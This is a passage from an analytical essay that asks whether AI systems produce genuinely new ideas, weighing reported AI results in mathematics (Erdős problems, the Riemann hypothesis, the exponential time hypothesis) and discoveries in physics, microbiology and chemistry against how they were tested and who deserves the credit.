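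The person reading the answers can also introduce hindsight. If a model produces 1,000 speculative replies and a researcher picks the one that resembles Einstein's theory, the researcher is relying on knowledge of the answer that nobody had at the time. A fair trial would make the model choose which of its own ideas to defend.

Choosing relativity as the test also relies on hindsight. People pick it because the radical answer turned out to be right, but the conservative answer is often right instead. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he said it would be. When he later discovered that Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, he proposed another unseen planet, which people named Vulcan, but no such planet exists.

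The two cases looked much alike before they were solved, and a sensible person in 1911 who knew about Neptune had good reason to suspect unseen matter near Mercury. A system that always responded to an anomaly by rewriting the laws of physics would pass a test on Mercury and fail one on Uranus. A good Einstein test would include both kinds of case and penalize the system for proposing new laws when the existing ones were adequate. It would also keep the choice of cases secret, which is no longer possible for relativity.

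### Tests that don't need old text

Another approach is to give a strong modern model a disguised version of the problem. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues' *AInstein* turns landmark discoveries into conceptual puzzles without the field's terminology, and the model has to reconstruct the solution. This avoids both the shortage of old text and the weakness of historical models.

The drawback is that a model may recognise the disguised problem. Any current chatbot would instantly recognise a puzzle about a passenger in a sealed box who can't tell whether the box is resting or accelerating, even if it never used the word "gravity". A correct answer could therefore be derived or remembered. Failures are easier to interpret, since a model that has read the solution many times and still can't reconstruct it probably doesn't understand it very well. Also, whoever writes the puzzle has already separated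 the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones, which was a large part of the original work.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests using a discovery too recent to be in the model's training data. Researchers could then test a model trained on the full range of modern science. They would have to run the test before the discovery entered the training data of newer models, and they might not know for years whether it was as important as it seemed. But a series of such tests, on ordinary good discoveries as well as great ones, seems more practical than trying to train a model only on what was available in 1911.

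Researchers can also use a simulated world instead of historical knowledge. Zhang describes how the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues trained a model on many artificial planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about how the planets moved, but the researchers found that it had inferred a different law of force for each system, all of them wrong. A model can evidently learn patterns in the motion without finding the single law behind them, much as Kepler described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them. However, this was a specialised model trained on orbits, and a current language model that can write equations and test them with code might do better on the same data.

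Newton's law is also in textbooks, so a general-purpose model could simply recall it. The Albert Benchmark, from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, avoids this problem by using simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws. A model can't have read about a newly invented law, and the examiner can check a proposed law by testing whether it predicts the results of new experiments in the same world.

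How well a test of this kind measures invention depends on how the simulated world's laws differ from ours. If gravity there weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square, a system could discover that by fitting a curve, and would be exploring Newton's conceptual space without changing it. If the order of two events depended on the observer, and the instructions didn't mention time, the system would have to do something closer to what Einstein did. The designer would still have thought of the law first, so success would show psychological creativity in Boden's sense.

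## Do the mathematical results of 2025 and 2026 contain new ideas?

Software can check a mathematical proof in a day, while judging a new board game can take years of play. Language models also have a much longer record in mathematics than in game design. By late November 2026, that record included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the best-known open problem in mathematics. But a theorem can be new, important and correct even if every idea in its proof is old.

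A mathematician, or a model, might do any of five things:

1. find an answer that is already in the literature;
2. apply a known method in a new place;
3. devise a new method;
4. pose a conjecture that proves fruitful;
5. create a new theory, with concepts that other people go on to use.

Applying a known method is problem solving, while posing a conjecture or creating a theory is invention. Finding a new method to answer someone else's question falls between the two, because the method is a new idea. AlphaGo's move 37 was a similar case.

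### Answers that already existed

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten that were previously unsolved. Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. His site listed the problems as "open" because he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Finding them was useful, especially where different fields use different words for the same thing, but it added no new mathematics.

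The formalisation of Fermat's last theorem involved far more work and, in one sense, no more invention. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles completed its proof in 1994. Formalising the proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, with all the steps experts normally leave to the reader. Agents running Anthropic's Claude did this in eleven days, according to Atlantico's *L'IA, moteur absolu de la découverte scientifique* (2026). They must have made many small choices about definitions and missing steps, but the decisive ideas came from Wiles and the people he built on, so the amount of correct deduction in a result is a poor guide to its originality.

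### Erdős problems that really were open

In 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a system combining language models with Lean had solved nine open Erdős problems without help. Two of them had been open for 56 years, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). A problem's age is weak evidence of its difficulty, though, because many Erdős problems never attracted much attention and were solved as soon as someone made a modest effort. Without a reason to think that the nine proofs needed new methods, it is safest to count them as new applications of known methods.

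The unit distance problem is a much better case. It asks how many pairs among *n* dots on a sheet of paper can be exactly one inch apart. Nine dots spaced an inch apart in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives twelve. Erdős got more pairs from large grids by choosing the spacing cleverly. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so if an inch equals √65 grid steps, a dot in the middle of the grid has 16 others an inch away instead of four. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better than this, and an OpenAI model disproved it.

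OpenAI says the proof brought "unexpected, sophisticated ideas from algebraic number theory" to an elementary question in geometry. The connection wasn't entirely new, since Erdős's construction depends on which numbers are sums of two squares, but the model took it much further than anyone had. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI had asked to check the proof, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that this was the only interesting result AI had produced autonomously so far. The proof is an excellent example of applying known methods in a new place. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes a smaller example from 2025, in which GPT-5 solved a problem for the mathematician Johannes Schmitt using techniques from a different part of algebraic geometry.

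Some of these problems may have been easier than they looked. Scientific American judged that another proof by an OpenAI model combined methods people had already tried and got a little more out of them. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the magazine that a problem's reputation for difficulty can be self-fulfilling, because experts and students then spend less time on it. He expects models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

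### How often does a model succeed?

Companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom mention the ones they fail to solve. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tried to correct for this by testing models on a set list of problems. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open, all of which he considered both difficult and significant. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of that standard. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean.

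A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and various setups, and it solved three more:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
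| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works, and its largest number is 7 rather than 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra disproved this.

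Another 172 attempts on the other problems produced nothing. All the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, although every successful attempt was cheap. The prices companies quote may leave out such failures. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten major open problems, and said that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That figure covers problems on which the model succeeded.

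Having to write everything in Lean also lowers the scores. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised. The scores go out of date quickly, too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single release by OpenAI.

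A disproof can also succeed without much of a method. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when polynomials can reverse the effect of other polynomials. Several independent mathematicians have verified the counterexample, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. They could do this by checking the example itself, whether the search that found it was clever or just long.

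### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where a quantity such as speed becomes infinite. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that singularities can form in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company had started work on the problem a week earlier.

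The controversy is about whether the proof used unpublished research by outside mathematicians. OpenAI has denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The answer matters for judging the proof's originality as well as for the prize. If the model came up with the main idea, that idea could be a new method for one of the hardest problems in mathematics, whereas carrying out somebody else's plan would be much less original.

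It is also unclear which argument to examine. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem by a different argument, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. So the theorem is probably correct, but it is too early to say what the new idea was or whose it was.

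On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who studies how many steps computations need, counted 372 major results among them. Only some came with Lean proofs. Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people appeared to have understood almost none of the results.

One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the unique games conjecture. A unique game is a set of rules that each link two unknowns, so that choosing a value for one fixes the other. The conjecture is that no efficient method can distinguish games in which nearly all the rules can be satisfied at once from games in which hardly any can, unless efficient methods also exist for a huge class of other hard problems. Researchers had shown that if the conjecture is true, the best approximate methods for many practical problems cannot be improved.

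Proofs in this area often represent a proposed solution as a long table, or code, designed so that reading a few entries will probably reveal any error. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the conjecture for as long as he had known her. After a first look, she told him that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code", built by a strange recursive construction and unlike either of the codes researchers normally use. She also found the paper horribly written and suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

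That is good evidence of a new method. Moshkovitz knows the existing tools extremely well and had no reason to flatter OpenAI. But she was reacting on the first evening, and the code could turn out to be a known object in another form. If other researchers start using it on other problems, the evidence will be much stronger.

### The exponential time hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem asks whether some setting of *n* on/off switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 switches. The best earlier algorithms needed roughly 1.31ⁿ steps, which is less than a trillion for 100 switches. Around 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, under which such improvements have a limit because every algorithm needs at least *c*ⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed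 number *c* greater than 1.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that it says beats every such *c* once *n* is large enough. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the algorithm can also count the settings that work. The Lean version proves a slightly lower speed than the paper claims, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. The algorithm is not fast enough to settle whether P equals NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

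Hours later Anthropic announced that its own model had produced a nearly identical proof, and both companies dated their proofs to 16 October, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. This doesn't necessarily mean that the idea was already implicit in the literature both models had read, since human mathematicians also make discoveries simultaneously. János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky developed non-Euclidean geometry independently within a few years of each other, and nobody concludes from this that it wasn't new.

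Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported on 7 November that they had not yet reached a conclusion. Later that month, Aaronson wrote about the refutation as a fact, while Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still treated it as a claim. Two companies have produced formal proofs, so an outright error seems unlikely. The review should also help show what is new in the algorithm, which the Lean code can't do.

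AFP interviewed all three reviewers, and The Standard published their answers. Williams felt vindicated. Paturi was surprised, and said that the research built around the hypothesis would not simply disappear. Impagliazzo wished a person had made the discovery and could explain how they thought of it. He said that when people solve a problem, they also share the thinking that led to the solution, which is "often more valuable than the solution itself".

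### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies a tight limit on how much the number of primes up to any given number can differ from the standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof, 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with Claude over about six weeks.

This proof has been checked much more thoroughly than the others. Within a day, volunteers had confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves exactly the statement number theorists had already vetted, and that several independent checkers accept it. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certify the proof as correct and look forward to work explaining "the new ideas" in it.

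Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length, describes one of these ideas. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, where polynomials replace whole numbers. In that setting, Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to bound the number of solutions to an equation. He constructed a polynomial that equals zero at every solution with multiplicity *m*, meaning that it has *m* zeros stacked at each of those points. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros in total, so there are at most *D*/*m* solutions.

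Derivatives show the multiplicity of a function's zeros. For example, *x*² has a double zero at 0, so both *x*² and its derivative 2*x* equal zero there. But a whole number such as 12 has no derivative, so Stepanov's argument doesn't carry over directly. Alpöge says he had already steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simplified version of the problem. Claude then suggested imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, it proposed a chain about √*X* steps long. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, and says there were tens of such moments.

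The proof partly applies a known method, Stepanov's, in a new setting. But Stepanov's method needed an ingredient that whole numbers lack, and finding a workable substitute seems to count as a new method. Alpöge and Claude both deserve credit for it, since Alpöge chose the analogy and the setting, and Claude supplied some of the decisive steps.

This account of who did what relies on Alpöge's word. Lean verifies the proof but doesn't show how it was found, and he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and was about to go public at the time. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he also said he released the argument before mastering the mathematics around it, so even his view of which steps mattered most may change.

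In an earlier attempt, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked a research version of Claude to try the hypothesis and left all the mathematical decisions to it. Anthropic says Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. When asked to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and obtained a new bound related to the problem, but not a proof. Expert steering may explain why Alpöge's result was different, but AI had also progressed rapidly in the months between the two attempts.

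Sutherland's explanation, that some hard problems are easier than they seem, is less convincing here because people had singled out this problem in advance as exceptionally difficult for AI. Mowshowitz reports that 35 days before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao said it needed "something beyond current AI" and suggested 2050 as a date for a solution. But Scientific American notes that most serious mathematicians avoided the problem because they expected to waste their time, which is the situation Sutherland describes. Alpöge expects a much shorter proof, which would help settle whether the problem was easy.

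### Old tricks and new ones

Three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two ways of combining the entries of a grid of numbers. For a 2×2 grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Despite this similarity, there are fast methods for the determinant of a large grid and none for the permanent. Valiant conjectured that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an *n*×*n* grid with a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. Anthropic's proof shows that the circuit needs at least about

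exp(*k* × (log *n*)^(4/3))

steps for some constant *k*. A fixed power of *n* is exp(*k* × log *n*), so this eventually exceeds all of them.

In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson writes that, on first impression, both proofs seem to compress a computation in some highly nontrivial way and then finish with diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Georg Cantor used diagonalization in the nineteenth century to show that some infinities are larger than others. Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, a research programme aimed at a closely related question. Since diagonalization is old, whatever is new in the models' proofs seems to be in the compression.

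The next day OpenAI published a proof that the best possible exponent for multiplying matrices is exactly 9/4. With the best possible method, the work of multiplying two *n*×*n* matrices therefore grows about as fast as *n*^2.25. AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications give an exponent of about 2.79, and the human record in 2024 was about 2.37. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the proof uses a different task, checking that none of several lists contains a repeated entry. Any exponent below 9/4 would let someone compress the circuits for this task beyond a limit researchers had already established. Deriving a contradiction this way is standard, but the connection between matrices and lists is apparently new.

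This result is less secure than the Riemann proof. The Lean version covers only circuits without division. Kasanmascheff also reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun has a competing claim that the exponent is 2, so at least one of the two claims must be wrong. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson says he now assumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise, but that people may take years to understand these proofs.

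Three academics, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, have made the clearest statement about where an idea came from. They published an algorithm for the classic problem of finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. It makes no random choices, and its running time grows in direct proportion to the size of the input, a combination researchers had sought for decades. Aaronson quotes their statement that GPT-6.2 Astra "entirely generated" the main ideas, with minimal human intellectual input. Academics usually have a strong incentive to claim the main ideas for themselves, so their statement is more persuasive than a company's announcement.

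### Is any of this a new theory?

Mathematicians recognise a new theory partly by its concepts. Évariste Galois, for example, studied equations through the symmetries of their solutions. The concept of a group grew out of this work, and mathematicians still use it, often for questions that have nothing to do with equations. None of the results from 2025 and 2026 has had time to yield a concept that has lasted and spread in this way.

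Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* goes further, saying that many of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, the objects that encode matrix multiplication. Such a framework would be the best candidate for a theory made by AI, but the article names no mathematician who has identified it, and Aaronson's accounts don't mention one. He does describe compression in the permanent proofs, and the matrix proof also relies on compressing circuits, but it is unclear whether the two techniques are related beyond the name.

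A method that others adopt is a better sign of a new idea. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof begins with OpenAI's announcement on 6 October of a result about Stepanov determinants, so one company's AI-generated mathematics may already have contributed to another's. His 17 million lines of Lean must also contain many definitions, and a few may be concepts that mathematicians will want to keep, though someone would first have to find them.

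### Can AI pose good conjectures?

Computer programs were generating conjectures long before language models existed. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston wrote Graffiti, a program that searched for inequalities between properties of graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Graffiti kept an inequality only if the inequality held for every graph in its collection and, for at least one of those graphs, gave a better bound than its earlier conjectures. Mathematicians wrote dozens of papers about these conjectures. In 1988, for example, Fan Chung proved Graffiti's conjecture that the average distance between points in a connected graph is never greater than the size of the largest set of points in which no two are joined by a line.

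The Ramanujan Machine, from the Technion in Israel, looks for formulas for constants such as π and *e*. It calculates many expressions of a chosen form to high precision and looks for matches. One of its discoveries was

*e* / (*e* − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …)))

Agreement to dozens of digits makes a coincidence very unlikely, but each match is still a conjecture until somebody proves it. In both programs, people chose the kind of statement to look for, and the computer explored the possibilities.

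Language models have no such restriction, yet all the famous results above answer questions that people asked. Riemann, Erdős and Valiant posed theirs decades ago. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture in 2009 about when quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones, and Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that AI has now proved it. The focus on existing questions partly reflects what companies ask their models to do, since solving a famous problem impresses people much more than proposing an obscure one. There is little evidence here that the models can pose good conjectures, though these results don't show that they can't.

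AI systems do make conjectures on the way to a proof. Claude's chain of length √*X* was a guess that worked. The matrix exponent is a stronger example, because people had asked what the exponent was, and many experts were confident that it was 2. OpenAI's model had to find the value 9/4 as well as prove it. That is further from ordinary problem solving than proving a statement someone else has written down, but it is still far from asking a question nobody had thought of.

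The reviewers of the exponential time hypothesis disagree about how long research will remain a human job. Paturi told AFP that shaping the frontier of research is still within human capacity. Impagliazzo expects AI to do most of the solving soon, leaving people to verify and explain the results until AI improves further. He has no idea what research will be like next year.

Training a model to pose good conjectures would also be harder than training it to prove them, because a conjecture's truth doesn't measure its value. The exponential time hypothesis has been fruitful because it let researchers compare the difficulty of hundreds of problems. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers relied on it, according to GeekWeek. If the disproofs are correct, a verifier that rewarded only true conjectures would have given it no reward.

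## Has an AI proposed a new scientific theory?

A scientific theory, unlike a theorem, has to agree with observations, including ones that nobody has made yet, and it has to explain more than one fact. Le Verrier used Newton's account of gravity to work out where to look for an unseen planet beyond Uranus. The planet was a hypothesis, while Newton's account is a theory because the same principles cover planets, tides and falling apples. AI systems have proposed many hypotheses, some of which have passed laboratory tests, but it is much less clear that any system has proposed a theory.

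### Solutions, laws and frameworks

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, sort discoveries in physics by what is new about them:

| What is new | Human examples | AI examples |
|---|---|---|
| A solution or capability | Transistors, antennas | Predicting protein shapes and weather |
| An equation or law | Kepler's laws, the Standard Model of particle physics | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
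| A mathematical framework or principle | Calculus, field theory | ? |

According to the paper, no AI has successfully used a new principle or invented a new mathematical framework. A framework that an AI proposed recently would not count as a success until physicists had found that it worked.

The empty cell resembles Boden's transformational creativity, but it doesn't quite settle whether an AI has proposed a theory, because the Standard Model, one of the deepest theories in science, is in the middle row. The boundaries between rows are also loose, as Shalyt and colleagues admit. General relativity counts as a framework and Karl Schwarzschild's solution of its equations counts only as a solution, yet that solution led physicists to black holes.

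They think the more serious gap is in how AI systems make discoveries. Current systems are good at judging how well a hypothesis fits the data (induction, as the term is used here) and are getting better at working out a theory's consequences (deduction). But many of the great advances in physics began with abduction, the proposal of a new hypothesis to explain something puzzling. One of their examples is general relativity, which Einstein developed by starting with principles and looking for tests afterwards.

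### Is AI moving away from explanation?

Shalyt and colleagues also claim that AI is repeating the history of physics in reverse. People began by predicting eclipses from repeating patterns, went on to laws such as Kepler's, and ended with theories based on principles. Early AI programs such as BACON looked for laws. BACON tried combinations of measured quantities until one stayed constant. In Kepler's third law, the constant combination is *T*²/*a*³, where *T* is the time a planet takes to go round the Sun, in years, and *a* is its average distance from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's. *T*² and *a*³ are both about 0.058 for Mercury and both about 141 for Jupiter, so the ratio is about 1 for each planet. The best-known recent systems, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold for protein shapes and GraphCast for weather, make excellent predictions without producing any law.

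When a law makes a wrong prediction, the error can show that a new theory is needed. Mercury's perihelion advances 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and this was a puzzle only because the theory gave a definite figure. A neural network trained on Mercury's past positions would have fitted the extra motion along with the rest, and nobody would have had a reason to look for a new theory of gravity. Shalyt and colleagues argue that a black box can only be re-optimised and can't go through a crisis as a theory can.

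The evidence for a backward trend is weaker. It consists of well-known examples, and Shalyt and colleagues say the trend reflects what people chose to build and is not a law of AI. The choice of problem could also explain the trend. Planets follow a short formula, but a protein's shape depends on thousands of atoms pulling on each other, and there may be no short formula for that. Shalyt and colleagues accept that an accurate prediction may be the best anyone can do in such cases.

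Language models are also an exception to this pattern, because they produce formulas and arguments that people can read. In early 2026 the physicist Andrew Strominger brought OpenAI a problem about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. He wanted their amplitudes, the complex numbers physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to scatter in a given way. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), he chose a problem that he and his collaborators had failed to solve but understood well enough to state clearly. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and a more powerful in-house model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it by hand and writing it up.

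OpenAI says the physicists had already worked out the cases with up to six gluons, and the model found a pattern in them that gave a formula for any number. This is close to what BACON did, although the algebra was far harder. Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at OpenAI who worked on the project, called the result the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. Strominger said his team might have found the trick the next day, or never. The result is a new formula within an existing theory, so it belongs in the middle row of the table.

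### A mathematician for hire

A result from October 2026 concerns a more fundamental problem in physics. Physicists often define a theory of forces rigorously by replacing continuous space and time with a grid, calculating on it, and then making the grid finer. This works well for electromagnetism and the strong force. But the weak force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, and physicists have struggled for decades to put it on a grid without breaking the symmetry that the theory depends on.

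Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist spending a year at OpenAI, published a 123-page preprint on the problem, written with heavy use of GPT-6 Astra. Martin Lüscher had solved a simpler version in 1998, and Craig proposed a strategy for extending that solution to cases including the Standard Model. He revised the strategy several times with Astra and outside experts, and he describes the final proof as led by Astra. Astra also carried out tests that Craig and his colleagues proposed, including checks in Lean.

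Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, wrote in *AI and Chiral Fermions* that Astra was playing the role of a mathematician collaborating with a physicist. He found it interesting that Craig, who as far as Woit knew had never written on this subject, had used AI to supply expertise he lacked. Woit had not tried to follow the details of the proof. If it holds up, it will put an existing theory on firmer ground, which is valuable but does not give physicists a new theory. Craig came up with the question and the initial strategy, and Astra did much of the difficult mathematics.

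### How bacterial DNA borrows a tail

In some cases in biology, an AI system has proposed the hypothesis itself. In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents based on its Gemini model that generate, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tested it on a question that his team had answered in unpublished work.

The question concerned stretches of bacterial DNA that spread from cell to cell by imitating phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to the next cell. These stretches of DNA code for their own heads but not for tails. A tail usually fits only a few kinds of bacteria, but the same DNA turns up in many species. After two days, the system's top suggestion was that the heads pick up tails from various phages, which lets the DNA enter different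 hosts. The team had found the same thing in the laboratory.

The check was unusually good because the answer existed and the system could not have read it. But New Scientist pointed out that the system had access to a 2023 paper in which the same team reported that this DNA spreads by stealing phage tails. At the time, the researchers believed the tails came only from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that the heads that carry the DNA can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés told the magazine that everything the system needed was already in print, in separate pieces.

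So the people supplied the question and most of the idea, and the system supplied a short last step. The step still deserves some credit, because the researchers who published the 2023 paper knew the subject better than anyone and had not taken it at the time. The system may have done better because it didn't start from the assumption that had held them back. The result is a tested hypothesis about one mechanism, and it doesn't change the rest of the theory of how genes move between bacteria.

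### An enzyme system without a function

In September 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude the much vaguer task of searching public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases that nobody had characterised. These enzymes copy RNA into DNA, the reverse of the usual direction. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of the enzymes in 21 hours, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20.

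The announcement was about one of the 20. In some phages, a reverse transcriptase gene sits beside a gene for an unknown protein and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The row resembles the repeats in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named the arrangement ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Their session records show that an agent noticed the repeats by looking directly at the DNA. An ordinary search program sorts sequences by features chosen beforehand, so it would miss an oddity that nobody had thought to list.

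Human scientists did the laboratory work and found that the phage produces a series of separate short RNAs from the repeats during infection. That suggests the RNAs might direct the enzyme, as short RNAs do in CRISPR, but nobody has shown this. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. A late-October revision of Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) still describes the system's function as unknown.

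Parts of the system were already known. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 paper had described the enzyme in one phage, along with the stretch of DNA beside it that codes for no protein. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to recognise the repeats in that stretch and connect them with the neighbouring gene.

A scientist at the University of Copenhagen disputes even that. He told the New York Times that Claude's finding matched his team's work and that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. The Irish Times ran the article as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

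If that is right, people knew about ART before Anthropic did. The discovery could still have been new to Claude, depending on whether anything the Copenhagen team typed ended up in the model's training data. The session records support Anthropic's account because they show an agent finding the pattern in raw sequence. But a model that had come across the idea in training might notice the pattern more quickly, and the records wouldn't show whether this happened. Anthropic could look for the team's conversations in its training data, or repeat the search with a model trained before the conversations took place.

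The history of CRISPR shows how far ART is from a theory. Japanese researchers came across CRISPR's repeats in 1987. It was 2005 before Francisco Mojica and others reported that the DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA, which led to the proposal that bacteria keep it as a record of past infections. Claude's contribution resembles the 1987 observation. Noticing an anomaly goes beyond answering a set question, and theories often begin that way, but the explanation is still missing.

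### Reactions from a robotic laboratory

In two projects at the chemistry company Molecule.one, AI systems chose a research topic and then helped test it. Both projects used Maria, the company's AI platform, which turns an idea into instructions for an automated laboratory.

In the earlier project, GPT-5.4 proposed working on a copper-based reaction that drug chemists use to join two kinds of molecule. The reaction is known for poor yields, and the model suggested that a mild oxidant called TEMPO would help. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* says that Maria ran 10,080 reactions and the mean yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists then repeated 14 representative reactions by hand, and 11 improved. To check whether the idea was new, the company searched the standard chemical databases and asked four outside chemists. People wrote the prompts and approved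 the experiments, but the model proposed the topic and the hypothesis.

The second project, in October 2026, combined Maria with Google's Gemini 4 Argon to seek a new reaction that would remove a single nitrogen atom from a molecule and join the parts on either side through a bond between carbon atoms. The system planned 384 experiments in half an hour, and chemists adjusted the plan. The experiments did not remove the nitrogen as expected, because two ingredients present in nearly all of them were incompatible, which neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed. One experiment happened to leave out one of the two, and it worked. In the next round, which chemists and AI planned together, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded, according to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*. The final round ran the whole process in a single container, and six of seven attempts succeeded.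 By 1 November the team had shown that the reaction worked for a broad range of starting compounds.

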